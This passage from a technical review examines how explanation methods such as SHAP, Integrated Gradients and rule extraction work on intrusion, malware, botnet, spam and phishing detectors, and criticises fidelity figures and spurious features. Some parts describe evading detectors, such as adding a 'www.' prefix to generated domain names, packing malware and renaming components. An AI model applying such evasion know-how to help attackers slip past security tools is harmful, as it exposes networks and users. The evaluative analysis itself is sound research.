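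On CIC-IDS2017, training on artificial flows gave a macro F1 of 0.96, compared with 0.97 for the original flows. Vela and Pellicer report that SHAP identified consistent features for original and artificial examples of password guessing, port scans and denial of service, but they give no score for this agreement. On UNSW-NB15, training on artificial flows reduced the macro F1 from 0.98 to 0.52, so any agreement on CIC-IDS2017 may not carry over to other data.

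Careful records let another expert reproduce the explanation, but its interpretation can still be wrong. Vela and Pellicer suggest that a report could cite a flow's long duration and high volume as signs consistent with data theft. But the detector never learned to distinguish data theft from other attacks, so the SHAP values support only the verdict "malicious". The investigator would have to establish the type of attack from other evidence. The study also describes password guessing as many short connections, but its guide for investigators treats flow duration as a sign of persistent connections in the same attack.

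Vela and Pellicer warn that SHAP values do not prove malicious intent, and that forensic examiners have not yet tried the system. A court should also ask where the training data came from, because even a perfectly documented SHAP value computed from CIC-IDS2017 could reflect the size of the Apache page.

### ExAI5G: rules and written explanations

Sheikhi, Kostakos and Loven (2026), in *ExAI5G*, combined attribution, rules and written explanations. They recorded benign traffic and eight types of attack on a 5G test network, using about 1.75 million records for training and 195,000 for testing. The detector is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. Integrated Gradients ranks its 29 features, and a decision tree at most four levels deep approximates its predictions.

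The tree's 16 rules matched 99.72% of the detector's verdicts on the test data. As with the surrogate that matched 97% of verdicts but missed most alerts, this figure is a poor measure of performance on the rarer attacks, because benign traffic and two kinds of flood make up 99.7% of the test records. According to the published precision and recall figures, the detector assigned about 760 records to the other six attack types. The rules disagreed with the detector on about 550 records overall, so they could differ from it on more than two-thirds of the rare-attack verdicts. A tree of the same depth trained on the true labels had a macro F1 of only 0.487, so 16 rules probably cannot cover all nine classes well.

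A more serious concern is that the model may be recognising when attacks were recorded. The most important features were the time since the recording began, the time since the start of the connection and the connection's serial number in the recording. The first and third increase as the recording goes on, so if the researchers ran each attack in a particular period, both would identify it without any sign of an attack, as the timestamp did for CADE. Sheikhi and colleagues instead say the ranking fits expert knowledge that timing and traffic volume reveal attacks. Retraining without the first and third features would test whether the model depends on them, but the study reports no such test.

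Four language models then turned the rule and the top five attributions into short texts. For one flood record, one model's text described the serial number, 598,269, as a sign of many connections. Many connections had been recorded by then, but a harmless connection recorded a moment later would have had a higher serial number.

The texts scored 0.91 to 0.99 on an automatic check of whether they were faithful to the attributions. The check tested whether words such as "high" and "low" matched the sign of each attribution, and the models had been instructed to choose their words that way. But a positive attribution does not mean that the feature's value is high. For the same benign record, one model called a time of 519 seconds "low" and another called it "high".

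Two security experts also rated 20 of the texts, giving averages of 3.7 out of 5 for faithfulness and 3.6 for usefulness in deciding how to respond. They saw the predicted class and the text but not the detector's attributions, so they could judge only whether a text seemed faithful. A fifth language model had given higher average usefulness scores, from 3.9 to 4.6. *From Detection to Response* (Islam and Saha, 2026) also used automated metrics to evaluate reports that a language model wrote about denial-of-service attacks. The gap between the human and automated ratings in ExAI5G is a reason for caution about such results.

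Sheikhi and colleagues' results give no reason to choose their detector over a more accurate random forest. Their detector's macro F1 was 0.854, while the random forest's was 0.989. They present the lower accuracy as a trade-off for transparency, but the detector's transformer is a black box too, and the kind of decision tree used to imitate it could also imitate the random forest.

### xNIDS: from explanations to blocking rules

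*xNIDS* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses explanations to decide what traffic to block. It also addresses a weakness of LIME and SHAP, which usually vary only the current input, although some detectors' results also depend on earlier packets. If a machine probes its neighbours with several protocols in turn, for example, the latest packet shows only one of them.

Wei and colleagues proceed as follows:

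1. Find a small number of earlier inputs that reproduces the detector's score to within 0.01.
2. Create altered copies of these inputs, with more copies near the latest ones.
3. Fit a linear model that selects a few groups of related features, and a few features within each group.
4. Turn the selected features into a rule that names the traffic to block and sets a time limit.

The xNIDS paper tested its explanations on four detectors, two of which used NSL-KDD. Removing the features that xNIDS ranked highest reduced detection more sharply than removing those chosen by LIME, SHAP, LEMNA, Integrated Gradients or LRP. Repeated xNIDS runs on the same input shared 81% to 91% of their top features, compared with at most 64% for LIME, SHAP and LEMNA.

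For a machine that was scanning the network, xNIDS picked out three protocols that devices use to find one another. Wei and colleagues say this matches the known behaviour of such scans. They may be right, but ordinary devices routinely use the same protocols, and Flood's automatic check for doubtful labels treats two of them as likely background traffic. To settle the matter, someone would have to inspect the packets or test the detector on harmless traffic of the same kind.

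A rule can block one flow, all traffic from one host, or similar flows from many hosts. The choice depends on the explanation and on whether most packets share an address, a port or a protocol. Network operators can also choose how strict the rules are.

| Setting | Malicious traffic blocked | Benign traffic blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Passive: block flows only | 74.28% | 0.32% |
| Assertive: follow the chosen scope | 95.72% | 1.46% |
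| Aggressive: block whole hosts | 97.34% | A large amount |

If the same rates applied all day on the network described earlier, with a million flows a day and 100 attack flows, the assertive setting would stop about 96 attack flows and block about 14,600 benign ones. The passive setting would block about 3,200 benign flows but let 26 attack flows through. Wei and colleagues then used the explanations to identify causes of false alarms and retrained the detector on additional benign traffic. After retraining, both settings blocked less than 0.04% of benign traffic, or fewer than 400 flows a day. These results come from the same attack scenarios, so the improvement could be smaller on a new network.

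The study compared its rules with those of an older signature-based system, but not with rules built from LIME or SHAP explanations, or with simply blocking the source of each flagged flow for a short time. It is therefore unclear how much of the result is due to better explanations and how much to the packet counts and the operator's settings. Tests on NSL-KDD could not answer this, because its records lack the traffic details needed to write a rule.

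Automatic blocking also makes a spurious feature more harmful, because a firewall applies the rule at once, whereas an analyst who reads a misleading explanation may still notice that something is wrong. Operators can exempt critical services, and the time limit restricts the damage from a bad rule. An attacker who can forge source addresses might still trigger rules that block innocent machines, so a cautious operator would start with the passive setting and have someone review any rule that blocks a whole host.

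*Explaining Intrusion Alert Decisions of Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Kumar and Thing, 2026) presents EXP-SEC, which explains alerts to fit analysts' knowledge of the field. This should make the explanations easier to use, provided the method doesn't filter out features that analysts would find strange. Analysts can catch a bad rule only if the explanation exposes it. For example, if a detector relies on the time at which traffic was recorded, the explanation needs to show that.

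## Explaining malware detectors

An explanation of a malware detector's verdict can refer only to the input the detector reads. If a detector reads a list of an app's permissions, the explanation can highlight the permission to send texts. An explanation for a detector that reads raw bytes can highlight only bytes, so an analyst still has to work out what they do. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Explainable AI for Malware Hunting* (Saqib, Mahdavifar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes low-level explanations, which name the characteristics behind a verdict, from high-level ones, which name the malicious activity. Most methods produce low-level explanations and leave the analyst to infer the activity.

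### Named app features

Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2014), in *Drebin*, built an Android detector that was light enough to run on a phone and explained its own verdicts. Drebin does not run the app. It reads the code and the manifest, a file that declares the app's components and permissions, and looks for about 545,000 possible features, such as permissions, system calls and server names. Its score is the sum of the weights of the features it finds:

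*f*(*x*) = Σ *w*ₛ, over every feature *s* that the app contains.

If the score exceeds a threshold, Drebin inserts the features with the largest weights into template sentences, such as "App uses hardware feature camera." This involves no approximation. *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) notes that the relevance values Drebin reports are exactly the weights of its linear model. They are attributions whose baseline is an app with no features.

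Arp and colleagues averaged these contributions over the members of four malware families. The three largest for each family were as follows.

| Family | Main behaviour | Largest contributions |
|---|---|---|
| FakeInstaller | Sends texts to expensive numbers | Call that sends a text (1.12), permission to send texts (0.84), phone hardware (0.57) |
| DroidKungFu | Takes full control of the phone and steals data | Trigger called SIG_STR (2.02), command for full control (1.30), trigger on a battery change (1.26) |
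| GoldDream | Records texts and sends data to a server | Call that sends a text (1.07), name of one server (0.93), permission to delete apps (0.58) |
| GingerMaster | Takes full control of the phone and steals data | Trigger when the user is present (0.67), call that reads the subscriber's identifier (0.64), permission to read the phone's state (0.55) |

The FakeInstaller features come close to describing the harm the malware does. Two of the three DroidKungFu features show only which events start the malware, so an analyst unfamiliar with the family would learn more about how to recognise it than about what it does.

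In tests on 5,560 malicious and 123,453 benign apps from 2010 to 2012, Drebin caught 94% of the malicious apps and wrongly flagged 1% of the benign ones. Arp and colleagues considered this false-alarm rate acceptable because the average US smartphone had 41 apps. But if each benign app had an independent 1% chance of being flagged, about a third of such phones would have at least one false alarm. Many of the wrongly flagged apps did send texts and read sensitive data. Arp and colleagues suggest that the explanation helps the user judge whether an app needs those abilities, but they did not test this with users.

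Melis, Maiorca and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Black-box Android Malware Detection*, extended the approach to non-linear models. They multiplied each feature's value by the slope of the score and scaled the results so that their absolute values sum to 1:

*r*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ (∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ) / Σⱼ |*x*ⱼ (∂*f*/∂*x*ⱼ)|.

An absent feature has the value 0, so it drops out of the explanation. This keeps the explanation short but omits any evidence from a feature's absence, such as an app not requesting permission to send texts.

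A random forest's score changes in steps, so it has no useful gradients. Melis and colleagues therefore trained a smoother surrogate on the forest's predictions and explained that model. On average, the surrogate matched the forest on more than 99% of test apps. As with the surrogates discussed earlier, this high overall agreement could mask errors on malicious apps, the rarer class. A 1% disagreement would amount to about 670 apps, and the test set contained only about 3,000 malicious ones.

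Their examples show why an analyst should know how common each feature is. The linear model recognised one malicious app partly by the names of three components, each of which appeared in 0.04% of malicious apps, or about two apps in the dataset. The model had in effect learned a signature, which the malware's author could evade by renaming the components. Another feature, which lets a user open an app from the home screen, appeared in 96% of benign apps and 94% of malicious ones. It barely distinguishes the two classes, yet it ranked first or second in influence in several explanations because they implicitly compare each app with one that lacks the feature. If the comparison were with a typical app, the feature's attribution would be close to zero.

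In one of the examples, the scores also contradict the text. Melis and colleagues write that the linear model misclassified a benign app and the forest classified it correctly, and they use the attributions to explain why. But they report scores of −0.17 for the linear model and +0.10 for the forest's surrogate, and in their paper a score of zero or more means malware. The scores therefore imply that the linear model was right and the forest was wrong.

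Later systems added standard attribution methods. PAIRED, a lightweight Android detector that Alani and Awad presented in 2022, uses SHAP, according to *Evaluating Rule-Based Global XAI Malware Detection Methods* (Li and Gadyatskaya, 2023). Others improved on Drebin's fixed sentences. *Why an Android App is Classified as Malware?* (2020) introduced XMal, which uses attention to pick out key features and then generates a description of the malicious behaviour. This description is closer to the high-level explanation an analyst wants, but it is harder to check than Drebin's sentences, each of which corresponds to one feature in the app. The texts that language models wrote for the ExAI5G intrusion detector were also hard to check, because their fluent wording concealed misreadings of the attributions.

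### Rules for recognising malicious apps

Li and Gadyatskaya also tested five methods that extract rules from Android detectors. They used 1,795 benign and 1,795 malicious apps from the CICMalDroid dataset. Some features came from the apps' files and others from recordings of the apps as they ran, such as how often an app made a particular system call.

| Method | Detector | Rules | Detector's accuracy | Rules' accuracy | Stability across runs |
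|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIRUS | Random forest | 55 | 99.0% | 92.5% | 96% |
| inTrees | Random forest | 12 | 99.0% | 88.2% | 0% |
| deepRED | Neural network | 3 | 95.5% | 89.0% | 0% |
| REM-D | Neural network | 2 | 95.5% | 86.4% | 0% |
| ECLAIRE | Neural network | 2 | 95.5% | 92.3% | 0% |

Stability is the average overlap between the rule sets from repeated runs. The scores of zero may overstate the instability, because the formula appears to count only identical rules. If so, a rule that changed from "more than 40 calls" to "more than 41 calls" would count as new. The number of rules is also a poor measure of readability, since ECLAIRE's two rules contained more than 100 features each.

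Li and Gadyatskaya did not measure the fidelity of SIRUS, but their accuracy figures set limits on it. The forest was wrong on 1.0% of apps and the rules on 7.5%, so the two must have disagreed on between 6.5% and 8.6% of apps, which puts fidelity between about 91% and 94%. The rules also had a precision of 87% on a balanced dataset, which means they flagged roughly one benign app in seven. They may help an analyst understand the forest but would be a poor replacement for it.

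One SIRUS rule gives a 97% probability of malware if an app asks to send texts or removes a certain accessibility connection at least three times. That figure depends on the dataset having equal numbers of benign and malicious apps. If only 1% of apps were malicious and the rule matched the same share of each class, the probability would be about 25%, so an analyst who saw "97%" beside an alert would be badly misled. Li and Gadyatskaya interpret the repeated removal of the connection as a sign that the app makes the phone unstable, but they did not test this.

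*An Effective Detection of Mobile Malware Behavior based on Explainable Deep Neural Network* also extracts rules, in this case from a network that detects mobile malware by its traffic. It builds a decision tree for each hidden layer and another from the hidden layers to the output, then merges them. The dataset, distributed by The Lab of Cyber Intelligence, has 99,147 benign and 31,857 malicious flows, and its only features are the sizes of the first nine packets. Labelling every flow benign would give an accuracy of 75.7%, so a high accuracy is less impressive than it would be on balanced data. The study reports accuracy, precision, recall and F-measure, which compare the rules with the true labels, but not fidelity, which would show how closely the rules follow the network. Even with perfectly faithful rules, an analyst would learn only that, say, the third packet was unusually large,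 and not which part of the app sent it.

More recent work uses rules as part of the detector's input. *AI-Driven Rule-Based Feature Scoring for Explainable and Adversarially Robust Android Malware Detection* (2026) finds combinations of features associated with malware, uses them to score each feature, and trains the detector on the scored features. It reports better accuracy and recall. The detector may still combine the scored features differently from the rules, so the rules explain it only as far as their conclusions match its classifications.

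### Raw bytes

A Windows program is a file in the Portable Executable format. It starts with a DOS header, kept mainly for compatibility with old systems. Further headers contain the information Windows needs to load the program, and sections hold the code and data. Unused "slack" bytes fill the gaps between sections.

MalConv is a neural network that classifies programs from their raw bytes. In *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries*, Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2019) applied Integrated Gradients to a version that reads the first megabyte of each file. The headers that Windows uses to load a program had more influence than the code section, although the code section's influence was also large. Some bytes in the DOS header also received attributions, even though they are the same in practically every Windows program. Demetrio and colleagues concluded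 that MalConv had learned spurious features.

Their baseline weakens the argument about the DOS header. They chose an empty file because MalConv found no sign of malware in it, whereas it gave a file of zeros a 20% score. Compared with an empty file, every byte of a program counts as a change, including bytes that all programs share. If the baseline were a harmless program, those shared bytes would get an attribution of exactly zero, because the formula multiplies by the difference between the program and the baseline. The attributions therefore show that the network responds to the DOS header, but not that it uses the header to tell malware from other programs.

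*Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection* (Perasso, Lozza and colleagues, 2025) used the same method and baseline on 210 malicious and 210 harmless files. It compared MalConv with BBDNN, a deeper network that reads only the first 100 kilobytes of a file. The table shows how the attributions were distributed, and its last column gives the remainder.

| Network and files | Code | Slack bytes | DOS header | Elsewhere |
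|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv, malicious | 51% | 9% | 7% | 33% |
| MalConv, harmless | 54% | 26% | 5% | 16% |
| BBDNN, malicious | 55% | 11% | 3% | 31% |
| BBDNN, harmless | 48% | 41% | 2% | 9% |

Code had the largest share in every row, but this does not refute the 2019 finding that the headers outweighed the code. Perasso and colleagues included those headers in "elsewhere", which they did not break down. The two studies also added up the attributions differently. Suppose one header byte has an attribution of 0.5 and 100 code bytes have 0.01 each. Demetrio and colleagues summed the values, which would give the code 1.0 and the header 0.5. Perasso and colleagues summed the squares, which would give the code 0.01 and the header 0.25.

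The attributions to slack bytes are more worrying, because these bytes have no function in the program. For harmless files, BBDNN's attributions to slack were almost as large as those to code. However, all the harmless files came from the system folder of a new Windows 11 installation, so the result might differ for programs from other companies.

Coull and Gardner (2019), in *Activation Analysis of a Byte-Based Deep Neural Network for Malware Classification*, had earlier taken a more favourable view of byte-based detectors. They examined the network that Perasso and colleagues call BBDNN and identified what its most active parts responded to in six ransomware files. Some responded to the names of Windows encryption functions, which an analyst would recognise as relevant to ransomware, and others to common instruction sequences. But the network cannot connect a function's name to the place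 where the program calls it, so a response to the name does not show whether the program ever uses the function.

In slides, FireEye (2019), the security company where Coull and Gardner worked, said that their findings partly contradict those of Demetrio and colleagues. It attributed the difference to the network's depth, its training data and how it combines information. The slides also show why a feature's location does not settle whether it is spurious. One feature the network learned was the presence of the Rich header, a record that Microsoft's development tools leave in a file. A missing header suggests that the program was built with another compiler, as is common for malware, but harmless programs built with that compiler would also lack the header. A developer could build the same harmless program with a Microsoft compiler and with the other one, and see how much the detector's score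 changes.

Coull and Gardner also found that a detector whose explanations look better may perform worse. They retrained the network with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training so that it does not rely too heavily on any of them. The strongest low-level responses to malware then spread from the headers to the rest of the file, but the F1 score fell from 0.919 to 0.869.

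### Programs drawn as pictures

When a detector classifies programs as images, Grad-CAM and similar methods can produce a heatmap. *The Road Less Traveled* (Brosolo, Vinod P. and Conti, 2025) describes a 2021 study by Iadarola and colleagues that applied Grad-CAM to a classifier of 8,446 Android samples from six malware families. The classifier's average accuracy was 96% to 97%, and the researchers used the heatmaps to choose between models that performed about equally well. This is a sensible use for a developer, who only needs to check whether a model relies on plausible regions of the image.

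An analyst who wants to know what a program does has a harder task. In the earlier 8 × 8 heatmap, one bright cell covers many separate runs of bytes. If the software first shrinks the picture of a one-megabyte file to the same 256 × 256 pixels, the cell covers 16,384 bytes instead of 1,024. The analyst has to convert the cell back to positions in the file, identify their sections and disassemble any code there.

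Brosolo and colleagues compared three methods on Windows malware: SHAP, a variant of Grad-CAM called HiResCAM, and occlusion, which covers parts of the malware image and records how the prediction changes. Their network sorts malware into 15 families and has no class for harmless programs, so a highlighted area helps explain why a file looks like one family rather than another, but not why it is malicious.

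For a family called Debris, all three methods highlighted the area just after the header, where the researchers found an empty region in the files that is peculiar to the family. An analyst could turn this into a signature, although an empty region does no harm in itself. For six other families, the heatmaps highlighted only broad areas at the top or bottom of the picture. The heatmaps for the Lamer family showed no consistent pattern, even though the network classified it reasonably well.

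The heatmaps also changed when Brosolo and colleagues ran the malware through a packer, which compresses a program and adds code to unpack it at run time. The network then relied less on the top of the picture and more on the bottom, where this packer leaves any data attached to the end of the file unchanged. Its F1 score was 35.7% on packed files, compared with 87.8% on the ordinary test set, but only a quarter of the samples could be packed, so the two scores come from different mixes of files. Adding packed samples to the training data raised the score on packed files to 51.1%. An analyst can learn little from a bright patch on compressed data until someone has unpacked the program.

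Brosolo and colleagues left the link between bright patches and code to future work. *An analysis of different xAI methods for explaining malware image classifications* (de Jonge, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, begins to make that link by mapping highlighted regions back to named sections of the file. It then covers those sections to see how much the classifier's accuracy drops. The mapping gives the analyst a place to start, and the change in accuracy tests the explanation.

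### Opcodes and call graphs

An opcode is the part of a machine instruction that specifies the operation, such as "add" or "call". A detector that reads a program's opcodes in order can highlight a stretch of instructions, which is much easier to find in the code than a patch of a picture. Li and Gadyatskaya describe a 2021 method by Kinkead and colleagues that uses a convolutional network's activations to locate the important parts of an Android app's opcode sequence. If LIME highlighted the same parts, that would be somewhat reassuring because the two methods calculate importance differently. But both could highlight code that merely identifies a popular software library, so the developer would still need to change the highlighted instructions and run the detector again.

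A function call graph records which function calls which, information that opcode sequences lose. In the earlier torch app example, a graph could show whether the function that sends a text runs when the user presses a button or as soon as the phone starts. The second would be far more suspicious, though the app's permissions and calls would be the same. *Enhancing android malware detection explainability through function call graph APIs* (2024) bases its explanations on the system functions in such graphs. GRED, the detector in *A novel graph neural network-based approach for android malware detection*, simplifies the call graph before a neural network analyses it, and offers several views of what influenced the result. A simpler graph is easier to read, but an explanation based on it cannot include functions that were removed.

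### Android dominates the evidence

The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Malware Analysis* found that research concentrates on Android, with less work on Windows, PDF files, Linux and hardware. The studies of raw bytes and pictures described above covered Windows. The LEMNA test described earlier covered PDF malware, as did a comparison of six explanation methods that also included Android.

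Android is popular with researchers, probably in part because each app has a manifest that lists its permissions under readable names. An ordinary Windows program has no equivalent list, so success in explaining Android detectors is weak evidence that the same methods would work on Windows. Linux runs on many kinds of processor, and the same source code compiles to different bytes on each, so bytes highlighted in one version of a program may not help an analyst recognise another.

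### How explanations go out of date

Malware authors write new programs and alter old ones to escape detection, and harmless software changes too. The resulting change in how features relate to labels is called concept drift. In the apps that Melis and colleagues used, 53.9% of the malicious ones and 3.2% of the benign ones requested permission to send texts, so finding that permission multiplied the odds of malware by about 17. Suppose that later malware mostly steals bank passwords and only 10% of it requests this permission, while the benign share stays the same. The permission would then multiply the odds by about 3, but a detector trained on the old apps would still give it the same weight. An explanation that reported this weight would be faithful to the detector but would greatly overstate the permission's value as evidence against a new app.

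One of the SIRUS rules has already become outdated in this way. It gives an app a 24% probability of being malware if the app does not request permission to read the phone's state and was built for an Android version numbered below 19, and 52% otherwise. New apps target much later versions, so they all get 52%, even though the rule still appears to depend on the phone-state permission.

New malware families cause a related problem. Drebin had difficulty detecting a family when Arp and colleagues left it out of the training data, but adding ten samples of it raised the average detection rate by more than 25%. Without such samples, any alert about the new family depends on weights learned from older ones, so the explanation can show only how the app resembles earlier malware. Drebin's 94% detection rate does not measure how well it detects later malware, because the researchers split their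 apps at random and the training set could include apps newer than those in the test set. Coull and Gardner avoided this by training on files from 2015 to 2017 and testing on files from 2018.

Attributions also depend on the baseline, as the port-scan example showed, so newer background data can change them even if the detector stays the same. In a linear model, the SHAP value of a feature that is present equals its weight times the share of background apps that lack it. If the permission to send texts has a weight of 0.8, its SHAP value is 0.78 when 3% of the background apps request it, but falls to 0.48 with a newer background set in which 40% do. A team that compares explanations over time therefore needs to record both the detector version and the date of the background data. After retraining the detector, it should also remeasure the fidelity of any surrogate on recent files.

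## Explaining botnet, spam and phishing detectors

A botnet's malware may be well hidden, but the infected machines, or bots, still have to contact their controller for instructions. *Enhancing DGA-based botnet detection beyond 5G with on-edge machine learning* describes this communication as the weak point that botnets share. Detectors can examine the bots' traffic or the domain names the bots look up. An explanation of a traffic detector's alert can refer to packet sizes and timing, but if a detector reads only domain names, the explanation can refer only to the characters in them.

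### Bot traffic

Bots follow a program, so they tend to send packets of nearly fixed size at regular intervals and mostly in one direction. Bouke and colleagues contrast this with human browsing and calls, which vary much more. An explanation that points to timing is therefore at least plausible. *SHAP-Enhanced Histogram Gradient Boosting for IoT Threat Detection*, which covers ten kinds of attack traffic from connected devices, picks out jitter, the variation in delay between packets. But a harmless thermostat that reports every minute is just as regular, so the analyst also needs to know what the device normally does.

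*BotStop* (Alani, 2022) describes a detector that examines the packets entering and leaving a connected device and uses only seven features. Seven features form only 128 sets, so exact Shapley values are practical to compute, and an analyst can take in the whole explanation at once. Zhang and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.9976 and a false-alarm rate of 0.31%, which would mean 3,100 false alarms per million benign packets. They write that SHAP made the predictions transparent, but do not say which of the seven features mattered or what anyone learned from them.

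Alomari, Alabdullatif and Khan (2025), in *An Explainable AI-based Network Intrusion Detection System for Botnet Attacks*, used Extra Trees, a relative of the random forest that picks its split points partly at random. The model had a macro F1 score of 97% on normal traffic and seven types of botnet attack. They explained it with SHAP, LIME and the Dalex software toolkit, and found LIME and Dalex fast enough for intrusion detection. Fast explanations are useful when there are thousands of alerts, but they can still be wrong. *Improving IoT Security With Explainable AI* scored SHAP and LIME explanations of botnet detectors for faithfulness and sensitivity.

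*Enhancing IoT Botnet Attack Detection in SOCs* introduces explanations while people are still labelling the training data. This could speed up labelling, but an analyst who reads the model's explanation before choosing a label may copy the model's mistakes.

### Generated domain names

A bot can find its controller by using a domain generation algorithm (DGA) to produce a list of domain names, which it tries one after another. The attacker can work out the list in advance and needs to register only one name, while defenders would have to block them all. Most of the lookups fail because nobody has registered the names, and a burst of failed lookups can expose the bot before it reaches its controller.

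*Robust Botnet DGA Detection* (Suryotrisongko, Musashi and colleagues, 2022) combines SHAP and LIME with open-source intelligence, which is publicly available threat information. Zhang and colleagues report that, of five algorithms tested on domain names from 55 botnet families, a random forest did best, with 96.3% accuracy. SHAP and LIME can show which properties of a name raised its score. A public report linking the name to a known attack is a more valuable check, because it does not depend on the detector and could contradict it. Zhang and colleagues present the combination as a way to overcome scepticism about the model's output, but they give no example of a verdict that it confirmed or overturned. They also note that the features are slow to calculate and that the model performs poorly on disguised names.

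Some detectors use more than the domain name. *Explaining Machine Learning DGA Detectors from DNS Traffic Data* (Piras et al., 2022) explains one that also uses when machines look up a name, what answers they get and how long they may reuse an answer. Such an explanation lets the analyst check these lookup details as well as the name's spelling.

*SHAP Interpretations of Tree and Neural Network DNS Classifiers* (Kostopoulos, Kalogeras and colleagues, 2023) uses SHAP to study the characteristics of individual botnet families. Some domain generation algorithms join dictionary words instead of random letters, giving names like "riverchair". *Interpretability-Guided Adaptation for Robust DGA Detection with Large Language Models* addresses these with SHAP and the language model LLaMA 3 8B. The explanations are probably harder to judge, since words like "river" also appear in many harmless names.

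### Five shortcuts behind 99.9% accuracy

Drichel and Meyer (2023) provide the best evidence of what explanations can reveal about these detectors in *False Sense of Security*, because they tested what the explanations suggested. They examined a convolutional network that reads a domain name character by character and was 99.9% accurate on equal numbers of generated names and benign failed lookups from RWTH Aachen University's network.

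After comparing 20 explanation methods, they kept five, including Integrated Gradients. They coloured each character by its attribution, grouped similar explanations and reviewed the groups by hand. They found five shortcuts this way.

| Shortcut | Pattern in the training data |
|---|---|
| Length | No generated name had more than 59 characters, but some benign ones did |
| Number of dots | Benign names averaged 7.12 and generated names 1.08 |
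| "www." at the start | 3,382 benign names had it, against 183 generated ones |
| Ending, such as .com | 274 endings appeared only in benign names |
| Validity | 7.64% of benign names could not exist, but every generated name could |

The researchers had to work out these rules from the coloured characters. Highlighted dots, for example, led them only to suspect that the network was inferring a name's length and number of parts. To test the "www." shortcut, they added the prefix to 585,907 generated names that the detector had caught, and the detector then missed 74% of them. Only about 0.3% of the training names had the prefix, so even a rare feature can give an attacker an easy way past a detector.

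They also removed all names generated by the Mirai botnet from the training data and tested the detector on them. It caught every name ending in .online or .tech and missed every one ending in .support. The detector had not been trained on .tech or .support names, but the attributions for .tech highlighted the letters "ch". The Swiss ending .ch appeared in 2,063 generated training names and only 51 benign ones. The detector had therefore classified the .tech names correctly for a reason unrelated to Mirai. A developer who explained only the errors would have missed this.

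To remove the shortcuts, Drichel and Meyer discarded invalid names and used each registered name only once. They then removed the parts that an attacker can change freely, leaving only the registered part ("example" in www.example.com).

| What the model reads | Accuracy | Benign names flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 99.9% | 0.3% |
| Valid names, each registered name once | 96.9% | 4.2% |
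| The same, without endings | 95.4% | 7.1% |
| The same, with endings but without subdomains | 93.1% | 7.6% |
| Registered part only | 89.1% | 10.5% |

The original 99.9% partly reflected easy cases, such as the many benign names that contained the university's own domain. The new test also left these out, so the detector did not necessarily get worse at every step.

A more realistic trial used training data from 2017 and about 311 million benign lookups that Siemens recorded in April 2019. The model that used only the registered part of each domain name detected on average 85.7% of each algorithm's names and flagged 0.5% of the benign ones, which could amount to about 1.6 million false alarms in a month. Drichel and Meyer therefore advise against acting on a single name. They propose a display that lists all the suspicious names one machine has looked up and colours the characters that influenced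 the model's classification.

The proposed system runs this model beside the original. If only the model without shortcuts raises an alert, an attacker may be exploiting a shortcut. The explanations also helped improve a different detector, a set of 360 decision trees, by showing that hyphens mattered for recognising the Redyms family. Adding a hyphen count to the trees raised the F1 score for that family by 53%.

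### Words as reasons for a spam verdict

Words are unusually readable features. An analyst has to learn what the standard deviation of packet length means, but anyone who receives text messages can judge whether "FREE" is a good reason to suspect one. Naive Bayes, a simple kind of spam filter, also gives each word its own term in the score:

log odds of spam = log[*P*(spam) / *P*(legitimate)] + Σ log[*P*(word | spam) / *P*(word | legitimate)].

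Naive Bayes is "naive" because it treats words as independent. Each word's term in the score is its exact contribution, so no post-hoc method is necessary. The drawback of assuming independence is that "click" and "here" count as two separate pieces of evidence even if they nearly always occur together.

In *Explainable AI under contract and tort law*, Hacker and colleagues (2020) used 5,574 text messages to argue that simple, explainable models can be good enough. The first two rows below give their word counts, and the last row combines them.

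| Word | Times in spam | Times in legitimate messages | Frequency per spam message relative to legitimate ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| free | 52 | 43 | 8 times |
| FREE | 134 | 1 | About 870 times |
| Either, if the filter ignores capitals | 186 | 44 | 27 times |

The figure of 870 is based on a single legitimate message, so it is very uncertain. The last row shows how preparing the data can change the explanation. A filter that ignores capitals would treat "Are you free tonight?" as much stronger evidence of spam than the lower-case counts justify.

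Hacker and colleagues also attribute 100% accuracy to a rule that labels a message as spam if it contains both "free" and "camcorder". This can only mean that every message matching the rule is spam. The rule would still miss most of the roughly 750 spam messages.

On the 1,839 test messages, a convolutional network was the most accurate model at 98.5%. Naive Bayes, the readable model, reached 97.7%, which is only about 15 more errors than the network. A random forest reached 97.6%, about two more errors than Naive Bayes. Hacker and colleagues write that Naive Bayes can beat more complex models when labelled data are scarce, and Zhang and colleagues repeat this. The claim is plausible because Naive Bayes only has to estimate how often each word occurs. But the experiment did not test it, because it used one training set of 3,733 messages and never varied its size.

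### Web addresses and logos

Phishing detectors often examine features of a web address, such as its length or number of dots. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2021 comparison of models on Ebbu2017, a public dataset of addresses. One was an explainable boosting machine, which learns a separate curve for each feature and adds the curves' values to get a score, sometimes with extra terms for pairs of features. A developer can read from a curve how address length affects the score.

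| Model | Accuracy | Errors per 10,000 addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.9732 | 268 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.9646 | 354 |
| Support vector machine | 0.9469 | 531 |

The interpretable model made about a third more errors than the random forest but a third fewer than the support vector machine. When a person will read the warning, the extra errors relative to the random forest may be acceptable because the interpretable model gives exact reasons instead of LIME's approximations.

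Even when an explanation gives a detector's exact reasons, those reasons can fail on new data. Mia, Derakhshan and Pritom (2024) used SHAP to compare how features contribute to phishing detection across datasets, and concluded that the features often depend on the dataset. If a dataset took its legitimate addresses from a list of home pages and its phishing addresses from full links that victims reported, length would separate the two very well, but a detector that relied on length would also suspect any long link to an ordinary news article. Omotosho (2026), in *Phishing URL detection and interpretability with machine learning*, also uses additional datasets to examine whether a model's features apply to other samples.

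Phishpedia, a detector from 2021, finds the logo on a web page, identifies the brand and checks whether the address belongs to that brand. It can therefore give a reason for an alert that the visitor can check, such as "this page shows your bank's logo, but the address is not your bank's". It needs no phishing examples for training. Zhang and colleagues report that it found 1,704 new phishing sites in 30 days, including 1,133 that no security engine on the scanning service VirusTotal had flagged. However, the reason depends on identifying the brand correctly, and the method doesn't work on pages that show no logo or one from a brand missing from its list.

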